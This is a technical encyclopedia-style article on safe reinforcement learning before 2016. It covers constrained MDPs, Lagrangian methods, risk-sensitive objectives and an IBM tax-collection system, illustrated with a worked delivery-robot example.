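# Safe reinforcement learning and machine-learning reliability research before 2016, and its reception in AI safety

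## Learning systems and their failures: the background

Safe reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning concerned with systems that learn by trial and error and must not do serious damage, either while they learn or afterwards. Reliability research is a looser body of work on how to tell when a trained model has stopped being accurate, how to correct for data that have changed, and how to keep a learned component working inside a larger product. Researchers had developed the basic methods of both before 2016, when AI safety was only beginning to find a place within machine learning. They came from several disciplines with separate vocabularies, and most were thinking about ordinary engineering problems. One favourite test case was a model helicopter that had to hover without crashing.

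Two mathematical descriptions of learning underlie nearly all of this work. The first is for systems that act, the second for systems that predict.

### Systems that act

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice. At each time step the learner, or agent, is in some state s and takes an action a. The environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will, then moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a) and yields a number r, the reward. "Markov" means that the state contains everything about the past that affects the future, so these probabilities depend only on s and a. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking each action in each state. Control engineers call the agent a controller, the environment a plant and the action a control signal. They tend to minimise costs, whereas reinforcement learning maximises rewards, but the mathematics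 is the same apart from the sign.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (2018), illustrates the model with an office robot that collects empty cans. Its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go home to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching on a low battery may run the battery flat, in which case somebody has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3. The designer has chosen rewards that make one breakdown cancel out three cans, so a robot that maximises reward will risk a breakdown whenever it expects to collect enough extra cans.

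The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along one run:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to a return of 1/(1 − γ) = 10, so discounting keeps an endless sum finite. It also gives distant harms less weight. A loss of 100 that comes 20 steps after the first reward is multiplied by γ²⁰, so it lowers the return by only about 12.

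G is a random quantity, because the same policy started in the same state can run into good or bad luck. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest mean, the expected return E[G]. Most algorithms get there through the value function v(s), the expected return from state s onwards, which satisfies the Bellman equation:

v(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

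In words, the value of a state is the average, over the possible outcomes, of the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Someone who knows p can calculate the best policy with a technique called dynamic programming. Reinforcement learning applies when p is unknown and the agent has to estimate what it needs from experience.

All of this assumes that the reward has already been chosen, but choosing one is harder than it looks. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, because it might find a way to capture them and still lose the game. Such a reward is a misspecified objective, meaning one that doesn't match what its designer wanted.

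### Systems that predict

A supervised learning system learns from examples and takes no actions. Each example pairs an input x, such as a camera image, with the correct output y, such as the label "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". The system selects a function f whose average loss on these examples is small, where the loss L(f(x), y) measures how bad a wrong answer is. The user cares about the expected loss on new cases.

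Using a test score to predict a learning system's performance in use assumes that the training examples and the later cases are independent draws from a single probability distribution P(x, y). Under this assumption, the average loss on a large set of examples held back from training is close to the expected loss in use. If the later cases come from a different distribution, the score is still a correct measurement for the original population, but it may not predict the loss in use.

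Suppose a pedestrian detector errs on 2% of daytime images and 30% of night-time images, and that 95% of the images in both the training and test sets are daytime images. The measured error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%. A buyer who runs the detector at night half the time will see an error of 16%, because the mix of inputs differs even though the model is the same. Statisticians call any such difference dataset shift.

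A reinforcement learner causes its own distribution shift. Its policy determines which states it visits, so its data change each time the policy improves. For example, an agent that has learned to drive well on the roads it used to take may know little about the roads its new policy leads it to.

### A delivery robot

The following example is deliberately tiny. A delivery robot stands at a depot and chooses between two routes. The slow route is worth 8 for certain. The fast route is worth 10 with probability 0.99, and with probability 0.01 the robot crashes, which is worth −100. The run ends after the one choice, so discounting plays no part. The expected return of the fast route is

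0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 9.9 − 1 = 8.9,

which beats 8. An agent that maximises expected return takes the fast route every time. Over 100 trips it has a 63% chance of crashing at least once. A policy may also randomise: if the robot takes the fast route with probability q, its expected return is 8 + 0.9q and its chance of a crash is 0.01q per trip.

Expected-utility theory implies that the agent is not making a mistake. If the numbers measure how good or bad the outcomes really are, including how to trade them off under risk, then 8.9 is better than 8 and the agent has chosen correctly. On this view, anyone who still prefers the slow route must think a crash is worse than −100 and should set the crash reward lower. The two routes tie when that reward is −190, and the slow route is better when it is below −190.

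The argument is valid, but its premise seldom holds in engineering. Designers usually choose convenient numbers for rewards to make learning work, and nobody has asked them whether 54 uneventful fast trips, each worth 2 more than a slow one, would make up for one crash. Correcting the crash penalty is also awkward when the requirement is a maximum crash rate. A firm that will tolerate one crash in a thousand trips cannot convert that limit into a penalty without first working out the rest of the problem, because the right penalty depends on how much each route earns and how often each one fails.

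The policy with the highest expected return can have a far worse worst case than a policy that does almost as well on average. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reproduce a three-state example that Matthias Heger devised in the 1990s. One policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and the other 310 + 2γ, so the first is optimal. In the worst case, however, the first policy returns 44 + 2γ, while the second still returns 310 + 2γ. Choosing the second policy lowers the expected return by 1 and raises the worst-case return by 266. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, noted that decision theorists had proposed many alternatives to the expected value and that most reinforcement learning researchers had paid them no attention. Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that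 practice had shown that expected return was not always the most suitable criterion.

Learning makes the delivery problem worse. A robot that is not given the crash probability has to estimate it, and the obvious way is to drive the fast route repeatedly. Fifty fast trips will pass without a crash about 60% of the time. The robot's estimate for that route will then be 10 instead of 8.9, and it would have to crash to correct the estimate from experience.

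### Three things called risk

The word "risk" had at least three meanings in this literature, and authors did not always say which one they had in mind. (Statisticians have a fourth: for them, risk is the expected loss itself, the very average that the safety-minded found wanting.)

In one sense, risk is the possibility of a bad outcome when the probabilities are known. If the probability of a crash is 0.01, for example, the remaining choice is how much weight to give that rare outcome. Variance and the worst case both measure risk in this sense.

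Another is error in the model. The crash probability of 0.01 is an estimate, perhaps from a few hundred test drives, and it could be wrong. If the true probability is above 2/110, or about 1.8%, the fast route loses its advantage. At 2% it is worth only 7.8. Considering the spread of outcomes does not correct this error, because the planner computes that spread from the same wrong probabilities.

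The remaining meaning is entry into an error state, which the designer wants the system to avoid regardless of the reward. For the robot, that state is "crashed", and the natural measure is the probability of reaching it.

The variance and worst case of a policy's return can both fail to reflect danger. García and Fernández describe an example from Geibel and Wysotzki in which an agent moves on a grid and, with probability 0.21, slips in a direction it did not choose. Reaching a goal earns 1 and everything else earns 0. Some squares are error states, and entering one ends the run. A policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance than one that heads for the goals, and every policy has the same worst case, so neither measure shows that the first policy is more dangerous. Expected return favours the goals, but it includes no penalty for an error state beyond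 the missed reward.

### The survey of 2015 and its map of the field

García and Fernández, of the Universidad Carlos III in Madrid, gave the subject its most widely used definition. For García and Fernández, safe reinforcement learning is the learning of policies that maximise expected return in problems where it matters "to ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints", during learning, during deployment or both. The two "or"s make this a generous definition. A method that wrecks a hundred simulated helicopters and ends with a careful pilot qualifies, and so does one that never crashes during training. (They also describe the return as "expected" where their formula gives the random sum. Here the return is always the random sum, since risk in the first sense is a matter of how that sum varies.)

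They divided the field in two. Methods of the first kind change the objective. Some maximise the worst-case return, either over chance outcomes or over the models that might be true. Others subtract a penalty for risk from the expected return or apply an exponential function to the return. A third group keeps the expected return as the objective but limits some other quantity. A few use measures from finance, such as value-at-risk.

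Methods of the second kind change how the agent explores and leave the objective alone. The usual exploration rules include a random element and don't account for danger. An ε-greedy agent, for instance, takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently rates best. The alternatives in the survey give the agent a sensible starting policy, derive a policy from a teacher's demonstrations, let a teacher advise or step in during learning, or use a measure of risk to guide exploration. The first three use outside knowledge. García and Fernández thought some outside knowledge was necessary in high-risk settings, because an agent without any has to enter a bad state before it can learn that the state is bad.

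García and Fernández admitted that their two categories overlap. Changing the objective changes what the agent explores, so methods in the first category also belong to the second. Constrained methods could go in either category, since they still maximise expected return; García and Fernández grouped them with the changed objectives because they considered adding a constraint enough of a change. Timing is a more useful distinction. Most methods that change the objective are meant to produce a safe policy at the end of training, and many of them must encounter dangerous states repeatedly before they learn to avoid them. Work on exploration is mostly about safety during training.

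Most of the methods in the survey had been tried only on problems with few states, or at least few actions, and between them they used more than a dozen different notions of risk. García and Fernández observed that this variety made a common benchmark hard to design, because methods with different safety objectives arrive at different "safe" policies.

Later writers have broadened the definition of safe reinforcement learning. In *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) classify existing definitions by four requirements: consistent performance, respect for constraints, an objective that matches the true one, and acceptance of human intervention. They find the first two in García and Fernández's 2015 definition, which takes the reward as given, and add the other two in their own.

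### The communities, and the alignment turn

Safe reinforcement learning was one of several research communities. Operations researchers had used Markov decision processes (MDPs) since Richard Bellman introduced them in 1957, and developed the theory of limits on expected cost. Control theorists studied how a controller could keep a plant stable when the model of the plant was inaccurate. Learning researchers used largely separate tools until the end of the 1980s, when Chris Watkins recast reinforcement learning in terms of MDPs. Statisticians studied samples that do not represent the population of interest. Industrial engineers had monitored production lines since the 1920s with control charts, which signal when a measurement drifts too far from its usual range. By the 2010s, engineers at internet companies were writing about how to keep a learned model running in a live product.

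The alignment turn is the period from about 2014 to 2017 in which concern about advanced AI became a research programme within machine learning. "Alignment" here means getting a system to pursue what people intend. Until then, the concern had been discussed mainly in philosophy, online and at a few small institutes, and it was about machines far more capable than any in existence. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought it to a wide readership in 2014. An open letter of January 2015, signed by many leading AI researchers, called for research on making AI systems robust and beneficial. In 2016 "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper by machine-learning researchers, restated part of the concern as practical research problems. By 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind both employed researchers to work on such problems, and their papers were appearing at the main machine-learning conferences.

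## Limits on expected cost: constrained Markov decision processes

A firm that will accept one crash in 200 deliveries can write that requirement down as it stands if its engineers use a constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP). At each step the environment yields a reward and also one or more costs, for example 1 for a crash and 0 for anything else. C is the discounted sum of a cost along one run, just as the return G is the discounted sum of the rewards. The problem is to

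maximise E[G] subject to E[Cᵢ] ≤ dᵢ for i = 1, …, K,

where the designer chooses the K limits dᵢ. For the delivery robot, E[C] is the probability of a crash on one trip, and d is 0.005. Some authors reverse the signs and keep an expected benefit above a threshold, but the problem is the same.

### From operations research to Altman's book

Operations researchers originally used these limits to allocate scarce resources, which had little to do with danger. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2021) give telecommunication networks as an example. A controller might maximise the traffic a network carries while keeping average connectivity above a target rate.

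Dynamic programming, the usual way to solve an MDP, is poorly suited to such a limit. It finds the best action in each state separately, but a limit on the total makes the choices interdependent, since a lower cost in one state allows a higher cost in another. Linear programming, which maximises a linear expression under linear conditions, can easily include extra limits. By 1960 several researchers had shown how to write an ordinary MDP as a linear program. *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* (Derman and Veinott, 1972) gave an algorithm for minimising long-run average cost under linear conditions on how often each action occurs in each state. Earlier methods had worked only when every deterministic policy eventually settled into a single set of recurring states.

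*Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) brought the theory together in one book, which researchers still cite for the basic definition. Altman reduced finite problems to linear programs, then extended the results to infinite sets of states and actions.

### The linear program

The reduction starts by describing a policy through the visits it produces. The occupancy measure of a policy is

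ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a),

the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. If r(s, a) is the average reward for that pair, then E[G] is the sum of ρ(s, a) r(s, a) over all pairs. E[C] is the same sum with c in place of r. Both are linear in ρ. Neither is linear in the policy itself, because a change of action in one state alters how often the agent reaches the others.

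Only some tables of non-negative numbers are occupancy measures. Visits to a state have to balance arrivals:

Σₐ ρ(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σₛ Σₐ p(s′ | s, a) ρ(s, a),

where μ(s′) is the probability that the run starts in s′. Any non-negative ρ that satisfies this equation for every state comes from some policy. To recover the policy, divide ρ(s, a) by the total for state s, which gives the probability of choosing a there. The constrained problem is therefore to maximise a linear expression in ρ under linear equations and K linear limits, and standard software can solve it when the transition probabilities are known and the states are not too many.

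A counting argument shows why the best policy may have to randomise. A linear program that has a solution has one at a corner of its feasible region, where the number of non-zero variables is at most the number of equations and limits. Here there is one equation per state, plus K limits. Every state the agent visits needs at least one non-zero ρ(s, a), so at most K other non-zero values are left over, and the policy needs to mix actions in at most K states. With no limits, K is 0 and a deterministic policy is enough. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves the same bound for long-run average rewards and costs.

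The delivery robot has one state and one limit. Its expected return is 8 + 0.9q, where q is the probability of the fast route, and the limit 0.01q ≤ 0.005 gives q = 0.5 and a return of 8.45. A robot that could not randomise would have to take the slow route every time and earn 8. (Over many trips it could simply alternate, which gives the same average without a coin toss.)

Suppose the firm relaxes the limit from 0.005 to 0.006. The robot can then raise q to 0.6, which adds 0.09 to its expected return, so the gain per unit of crash probability is 0.09/0.001 = 90. This is the Lagrange multiplier for the limit. Adding it to the loss of 100 already in the reward gives 190, the penalty at which the two routes tied. At that penalty the agent is indifferent between all mixtures of the routes, and at any other penalty it always takes the better route. No crash penalty therefore makes an even mixture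 the only optimal policy, although that mixture is optimal under the limit of 0.005.

### The Lagrangian method

The linear program requires the transition probabilities and a variable for every state-action pair. Learning algorithms more often work with the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = E[G] − λ(E[C] − d), with λ ≥ 0.

For a fixed λ, maximising L is an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, provided that rewards and costs have the same discount factor. The method searches for the right λ:

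1. Start with some price λ, often 0.
2. Find or improve a policy for the reward r − λc.
3. Estimate the expected cost of that policy.
4. Replace λ by λ + η(E[C] − d), or by 0 if that is negative, and return to step 2. The step size η is a small positive number in most problems, though its proper scale depends on the units.

The multiplier λ rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) assumes, as most of this literature does, that at least one policy keeps every cost strictly within its limit. Then, if L is maximized over policies for each λ, the smallest of these maxima equals the best return achievable within the limits.

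Equal values do not guarantee that the procedure ends with the right policy. With η = 4,000, the robot drives fast at λ = 0 and exceeds the crash limit by 0.005, so λ rises by 20. The same happens at 20, 40, 60 and 80. At λ = 100 the fast route is worth 8.9 − 1 = 7.9, and the robot switches to the slow one. It is now 0.005 under the limit, so λ drops to 80, the robot switches back, and the cycle repeats forever. Over many rounds the robot uses each route half the time, which is correct, but in any single round it either crashes at twice the permitted rate or gives up the fast route altogether. A smaller η makes λ swing less, but the robot still switches completely from one route to the other.

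Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that a widely used algorithm oscillates in this way on a problem with two actions. Convergence theorems for such algorithms typically apply to a mixture policy, which randomly picks one of the policies produced during training. As Lu and colleagues point out, the user must store all of these policies, and the limit holds only on average over the random choice, so the chosen policy may violate it badly.

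Newer methods damp the oscillation by adding a bonus for randomness, τ times the entropy of the policy. The robot then shifts gradually between routes as the price changes, with

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.9 − 0.01λ)/τ)).

With τ = 0.1 and the same step size as before, λ reaches 90 after six updates and q settles at 0.5. But q stays above 0.5 until then, so every policy before that point breaks the limit. Lu and colleagues prove that a method of this family, given a good starting policy, comes within ε of both the optimum and the limits after a number of policy updates that grows roughly as 1/ε³·⁵. This is much better than the 1/ε¹⁰ they list for Müller and colleagues' method, which covers only runs of fixed length. The guarantee is still slow, since making ε ten times smaller multiplies the bound by about 3,000.

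### Borkar's algorithm and safety during learning

An agent that learns from experience can't practically solve a whole MDP before each change to the multiplier, the weight on the constrained cost. *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes* (Borkar, 2005) instead updates a critic, an actor and the multiplier at the same time. The critic estimates how good each state or action is under the current policy, and the actor shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates. The critic learns fastest, the actor more slowly, and the multiplier slowest.

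The speeds come from step sizes that shrink at different rates. With steps of n⁻⁰·⁶, n⁻⁰·⁸ and n⁻¹ at update n, for instance, after a million updates the critic's step is about 16 times the actor's, which is about 16 times the multiplier's. These ratios keep growing. The multiplier is therefore almost constant while the actor learns, and by the time it has moved noticeably, the policy has nearly adjusted to the change. Borkar's analysis also uses the envelope theorem from mathematical economics. When the policy is already the best one for λ, the maximum of L changes with λ at the rate −(E[C] − d), and the resulting change in the policy has no first-order effect. The multiplier can therefore be updated using only the measured excess cost.

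Convergence theorems of this kind describe the limit as the number of updates goes to infinity. They require the step sizes to shrink at suitable rates and the agent to keep trying every action. They do not bound the number of crashes before convergence, and a multiplier that starts at 0 rises only after the agent has incurred some cost. *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic and Constrained Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2023) partly fills this gap by analysing convergence after finitely many updates, with the same three step sizes and a multiplier confined to a bounded range. The limit also need not be the best policy. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2015) applies the same pattern of updates to limits on the tail of the cost distribution, including limits on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), and proves convergence only to locally optimal policies.

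Even a bound on total violations can mislead if it lets caution in one round cancel a violation in another, since later caution doesn't undo a crash. If E[Cₖ] is the expected cost of the policy in round k and d is the limit, most theorems bound the sum of E[Cₖ] − d. Müller and colleagues argue for summing max(0, E[Cₖ] − d) instead. Over 1,000 rounds of the robot's alternation, the ordinary sum is 0 and the stricter sum is 2.5. At one trip per round, this means 2.5 more expected crashes during the fast rounds than the limit allows. Müller and colleagues gave the first Lagrangian algorithm whose stricter sum grows more slowly than the number of rounds, in small problems with unknown transition probabilities. Serious violations then become rare as a share of all rounds, but the guarantee doesn't rule them out early on.

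### Tax collection in New York

The best-documented early use of constrained reinforcement learning was at New York State's Department of Taxation and Finance. The department collects over $1 billion a year in overdue taxes, according to INFORMS's *2011 Edelman Finalist Tax Collection Optimization for the State of New York* (2011). (INFORMS, the American professional society for operations research, awards the Edelman prize each year for applied work.) *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Abe, Melville and colleagues, 2010) describes the system IBM built for the department. For each taxpayer in debt, the system recommends a letter, a phone call, a warrant, a levy on the person's money, a transfer to a specialised office or no action. The law requires a warrant before a levy, so much of a warrant's value comes from the actions it makes possible later, which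 an MDP can represent.

Staff time was one constraint. In the configuration Abe and colleagues published, the call centre had 225 hours a day, a phone call took 0.14 hours and a field visit took 0.625. Some actions also had caps, such as 2,000 phone calls a day. About 300 legal and business rules determined which actions were allowed in each case. One prohibited a levy on anyone without a perfected warrant, and another prohibited letters to invalid addresses.

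Altman's formulation limits a total over the whole run. This did not suit staff hours, because spare hours next year cannot be used for today's work. Abe and colleagues instead limited the expected use of resources across the current population of taxpayers. They assumed that the mix of cases in this population would stay roughly the same. At each iteration of learning, a linear program divided the available actions among groups of similar taxpayers.

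The system learned from historical records, so it made no trial-and-error mistakes on real taxpayers during training. Testing it on such records was harder, because those cases had been handled under the department's old policy. Abe and colleagues multiplied each recorded reward by the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action, divided by the old policy's. If the new policy issues warrants in 60% of a group of cases and the old one did so in 20%, the reward after a warrant is multiplied by three. The old policy's probabilities were themselves estimates. By this measure, the new policy earned clearly more than the old one. On two other data sets, from a charity and a department store, Abe and colleagues invented resource limits and found that learning under the limits did better than learning that ignored them until the final allocation. On the charity data, the gap was about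 4% of the original policy's reward.

The system went live in December 2009. In a follow-up with the same title, Abe, Melville and colleagues (2011) reported that revenue rose by $83 million, or 8%, from 2009 to 2010 with the same resources. Revenue usually rose by 2 to 4% a year, so roughly $40 to $60 million of the increase was above the usual growth. Warrants fell by 9% and levies by 3%, while the money collected per warrant and per levy rose. These are before-and-after figures without a control group, and the economy was recovering from a recession in 2010, so the system may not have caused all of the gain. The software could run two models side by side until one proved better, which would have been a stronger test, but the published results do not include such a comparison.

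Researchers in safe reinforcement learning seem to have paid this line of work little attention. García and Fernández's survey appeared five years after the tax paper, and the four works its overview of methods lists under constrained objectives include neither Borkar's algorithm nor the tax system.

### Choosing the cost, and what an average permits

Someone must still write the cost function for a constrained MDP, and it can be misspecified just as the reward can. If the robot's cost counts crashes but not near misses, the optimal policy may have many near misses. Separating cost from reward does make it easier to choose the numbers, because a firm can take a crash limit from a regulation or from accident statistics, whereas nobody publishes the value of a crash in deliveries. The firm can also use the multiplier to check its limit. If the limit implies that avoiding one crash is worth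 90 deliveries, the firm can ask whether that seems reasonable. Some limits are impossible to meet. If both routes carried a 1% risk, no policy would meet the limit of 0.005, and λ would increase without bound.

Another weakness is that the limit applies only to the average cost across runs. A limit of 1 allows a policy that incurs a cost of 1 on every run, but also one that incurs a cost of 100 on one run in 100 and none on the rest. The half-and-half robot meets its limit, yet people along the fast route face the full 1% risk whenever it goes that way. If costs are discounted, a late crash adds little to the total, so a policy can also meet the limit by delaying its crashes. On runs of fixed length, the designer can prevent this by leaving costs undiscounted.

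In response, researchers have proposed other kinds of limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven formulations. The table merges the two that differ only in whether a per-step limit can change over time, as a speed limit does along a road.

| Constraint | Condition | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[Σₜ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d | Rare runs with enormous costs |
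| Expected visits to unsafe states | E[discounted number of visits] ≤ d | Rare runs with many visits |
| Chance of ever being unsafe | P(at least one unsafe state) ≤ d | Long stays once the agent is there |
| Expected cost at each step | E[cₜ] ≤ dₜ for every t | Rare large costs at any step |
| Total cost, with certainty | P(Σₜ γᵗcₜ ≤ d) = 1 | The whole allowance in one accident |
| Cost at each step, with certainty | P(cₜ ≤ dₜ) = 1 for every t | A long series of small costs |

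Expected total cost remains one of the most popular choices, mainly because it fits the Lagrangian method well. Constrained Policy Optimization, a 2017 algorithm for neural-network policies, and Safe RLHF, a 2023 method for training language models, both use it. A limit on the chance of ever being unsafe is closer to what a regulator might ask for, but Wachi and colleagues note that it is hard to solve directly, and most methods approximate it. One approach limits the expected number of unsafe states, which also limits the probability of reaching at least one, because that probability cannot exceed the expected number. This can be very cautious. If an agent that enters a danger zone typically spends ten steps there, a limit of 0.005 on the expected number of unsafe states forces the chance of entry down to about 0.0005. The two quantities are equal for the delivery robot, because its run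 ends when it crashes.

Limits that must hold with certainty rule out rare disasters. *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes* shows that a problem with such a limit on total discounted cost can be turned into an ordinary MDP. The natural way is to add the remaining cost allowance to the state, so that an agent with little left acts more carefully. However, the delivery robot would have to take the slow route every time, which lowers its expected return from 8.45 to 8. Where every available action carries some risk, as in road traffic, no policy satisfies such a limit.

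An agent that has yet to learn the costs can still violate a stricter condition. Wachi and colleagues describe work on planetary exploration and medical treatment that requires the per-step limit to hold with certainty from the first trial. An agent can meet that requirement only if it begins with some outside knowledge, such as a set of states known to be safe and a reason to expect neighbouring states to resemble them.

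## Objectives that penalise risk

A limit on expected cost still permits rare disasters. Another approach is to penalise risk in the objective itself. The designer replaces the expected return with another summary of the return's distribution, and the agent maximises that summary. Several such summaries date from before 2016, and they would lead the delivery robot to drive differently.

### The worst case

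The most cautious rule ranks policies by the lowest return each can produce. That is −100 for the fast route and 8 for the slow route, so the robot takes the slow route. It would do so even if the fast route led to a crash only once in a billion trips, because the rule ignores how likely the worst return is. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Mihatsch and Neuneier called this worst-case criterion typically too restrictive.

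Heger showed in 1994 how an agent could learn such a policy by trial and error. His method modifies Watkins's Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, ordinary Q-learning moves the estimate part of the way towards the latest evidence:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where η is a step size between 0 and 1. Heger's version, Q̂-learning, keeps whichever is lower, the old estimate or the new evidence:

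Q̂(s, a) ← min( Q̂(s, a), r + γ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′, a′) ).

The estimates start high and can only fall. (Heger worked with costs, so his own formula takes a maximum instead of a minimum.) The robot's estimate for the fast route drops to 10 after one uneventful trip, then to −100 after the first crash, and stays there. A robot that always picks the route with the higher estimate therefore takes the fast one until it crashes, which takes 100 trips on average. It becomes cautious only after a crash, and a single false crash report from a faulty sensor would make it avoid the fast route permanently.

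Chris Gaskett tested Q̂-learning in 2003 on a grid with a cliff, where moves had uncertain results. As García and Fernández report, he found it so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good, and the agent did not reach the goal. The likely reason is that when any move can slip, careful and reckless routes have the same worst case, a fall, and the agent has no reason to prefer the careful one. Gaskett proposed a compromise, which replaces the maximum in ordinary Q-learning with

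(1 − w) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) + w minₐ′ Q(s′, a′).

At w = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning. At w = 0.5 the agent was about as pessimistic as Heger's, though it sometimes reached the goal. It remains so pessimistic because the formula counts the worst action even if the agent would never choose it. If one action at the cliff edge is worth 10 and stepping over is worth −100, the state scores −45. Gaskett's rule is pessimistic about the agent's own next action but still averages over chance. The delivery robot has no next action, so its estimate for the fast route settles around 8.9 at every w, and it keeps driving fast.

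### Exponential utility

Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, used a gentler criterion, the certain equivalent. This is the guaranteed amount that a decision-maker values as highly as the gamble. For an exponential utility function it equals

(1/β) log E[exp(βG)],

where β sets the attitude to risk. With this formula a negative β means risk aversion and a positive β means risk-seeking. (García and Fernández give the opposite signs in their general definition and these signs when they discuss the formula.) At β = −0.01 the fast route is worth about 8.02, so the robot still takes it, by a hair. At β = −0.02 it is worth about 6.1, and the robot takes the slow route. As β approaches 0 the value returns to the mean of 8.9, and as β becomes very negative it approaches the worst case of −100.

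For small β the certain equivalent is close to E[G] + (β/2) Var(G), which is why García and Fernández object that methods in this family equate risk with variance. The objection is fair only when this approximation is accurate. The fast route has a variance of about 120, so at β = −0.02 the approximation gives 7.7, but the true value is 6.1. The rest of the penalty comes from the distribution's lopsided shape, with one outcome far below the others.

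Exponential utility suits dynamic programming because the exponential of a sum is a product. Rewards that the agent has already collected multiply every option by the same factor, so they don't affect which option is best. Howard and Matheson could therefore solve fixed-length problems one step at a time, working backwards, and they gave a second procedure for problems with no end. García and Fernández cite two results from 2012 that connect this criterion to planning for the worst of several possible models.

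Learning from experience is harder because the estimate depends almost entirely on a few rare crashes. At β = −0.05, each uneventful fast trip contributes 0.6 to the average inside the logarithm, while each crash contributes 148. Mihatsch and Neuneier complained that there was no obvious way to build a model-free algorithm, one that learns without estimating the transition probabilities, but Borkar derived a version of Q-learning for exponential utility at about the same time.

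Mihatsch and Neuneier chose to transform the prediction errors instead of the returns. The prediction error is the bracket in the Q-learning update, the gap between the latest evidence and the old estimate. Their rule multiplies it by 1 − κ when the result is better than predicted and by 1 + κ when it is worse, with κ between −1 and 1. At κ = 0.5, bad surprises count three times as much as good ones. The robot's estimate for the fast route then settles where the two kinds of surprise balance:

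0.99 × 0.5 × (10 − Q) = 0.01 × 1.5 × (Q + 100),

which gives Q ≈ 6.8. The robot prefers the slow route once κ exceeds about 0.29, and as κ approaches 1 the estimate falls towards −100.

The rule needs only a one-line change to a standard algorithm. But as García and Fernández point out, the agent no longer learns the true long-term value of its actions. It has stored 6.8 for a route that is worth 8.9 on average. The rule also penalises surprises one step at a time, so when an agent loses 5 at one step and always regains it at the next, the rule can overstate the risk to its total return.

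### Variance and error states

Harry Markowitz's 1952 work on choosing shares gave investors a simpler formula: maximise E[G] − k Var(G) for some positive k. Under this objective, the robot switches to the slow route when k exceeds 0.9/120, or about 0.0075.

Penalising variance also penalises unusually good outcomes. Suppose a third route is always worth at least 8 and, one time in a hundred, is worth 108. Its mean is 9 and its variance is 99, so at k = 0.02 it scores 7.02. The robot therefore prefers the slow route, even though that route is never better and sometimes far worse. If the robot could discard the extra 100 whenever it won it, the third route's score would rise to 8, so the criterion rewards throwing away gains. García and Fernández cite Shie Mannor and John Tsitsiklis, who showed in 2011 that optimising mean minus variance can lead to counterintuitive policies.

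Maximising the Sharpe ratio (the mean return divided by its standard deviation) can favour policies that earn very little, because a nearly riskless policy has a denominator close to zero. The slow route's ratio would be infinite for any positive return, however small. García and Fernández describe a 2012 portfolio experiment by Di Castro and colleagues in which an agent that maximised this ratio almost never bought an asset that might default.

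Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) subtracted a multiple of ρ, the probability that a run ends in an error state, from the expected return, instead of using a measure of spread. The fast route then scores 8.9 − 0.01ω, where ω is the penalty for a crash, and the two routes tie at ω = 90, the same value as the Lagrange multiplier on the crash limit. An agent can estimate ρ with ordinary value-learning methods by counting 1 for entering an error state and 0 for everything else, without discounting. Like many methods that change the objective, this one learns only after repeated visits to error states.

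For a system that never stops, even ρ becomes uninformative. A machine with a 1% chance of failure per step and one with a 0.1% chance will both fail eventually, so ρ is 1 for both. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, use the rate at which the probability of survival decays:

λ = lim (1/n) log P(no unsafe state in the first n steps).

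The two machines have λ values of about −0.010 and −0.001. Lin and colleagues show that maximising λ is an exponential-utility problem in which the reward at each step is the logarithm of the chance that the next state is safe. They divide control between an emergency controller, which maximises λ against the worst action the regular controller might take, and a regular controller, which minimises average running cost. Their Q-learning algorithm updates the safety estimates faster than the cost estimates. Their convergence proof applies only if every action in every safe state has some chance of leading to a safe state.

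### Conditional value-at-risk

Banks have long reported value-at-risk, the threshold that separates the worst fraction α of outcomes from the rest. In 1994, Heger proposed a similar criterion for Markov decision processes, which ignores returns so low that they occur with probability below α. Value-at-risk does not depend on how bad the outcomes beyond the threshold are. The robot crashes on only 1% of fast trips, so at α = 5% the value-at-risk of the fast route is 10, and it would still be 10 if the penalty for a crash were a million.

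Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) averages over the whole tail:

CVaR_α(G) = (1/α) ∫₀^α F⁻¹(u) du,

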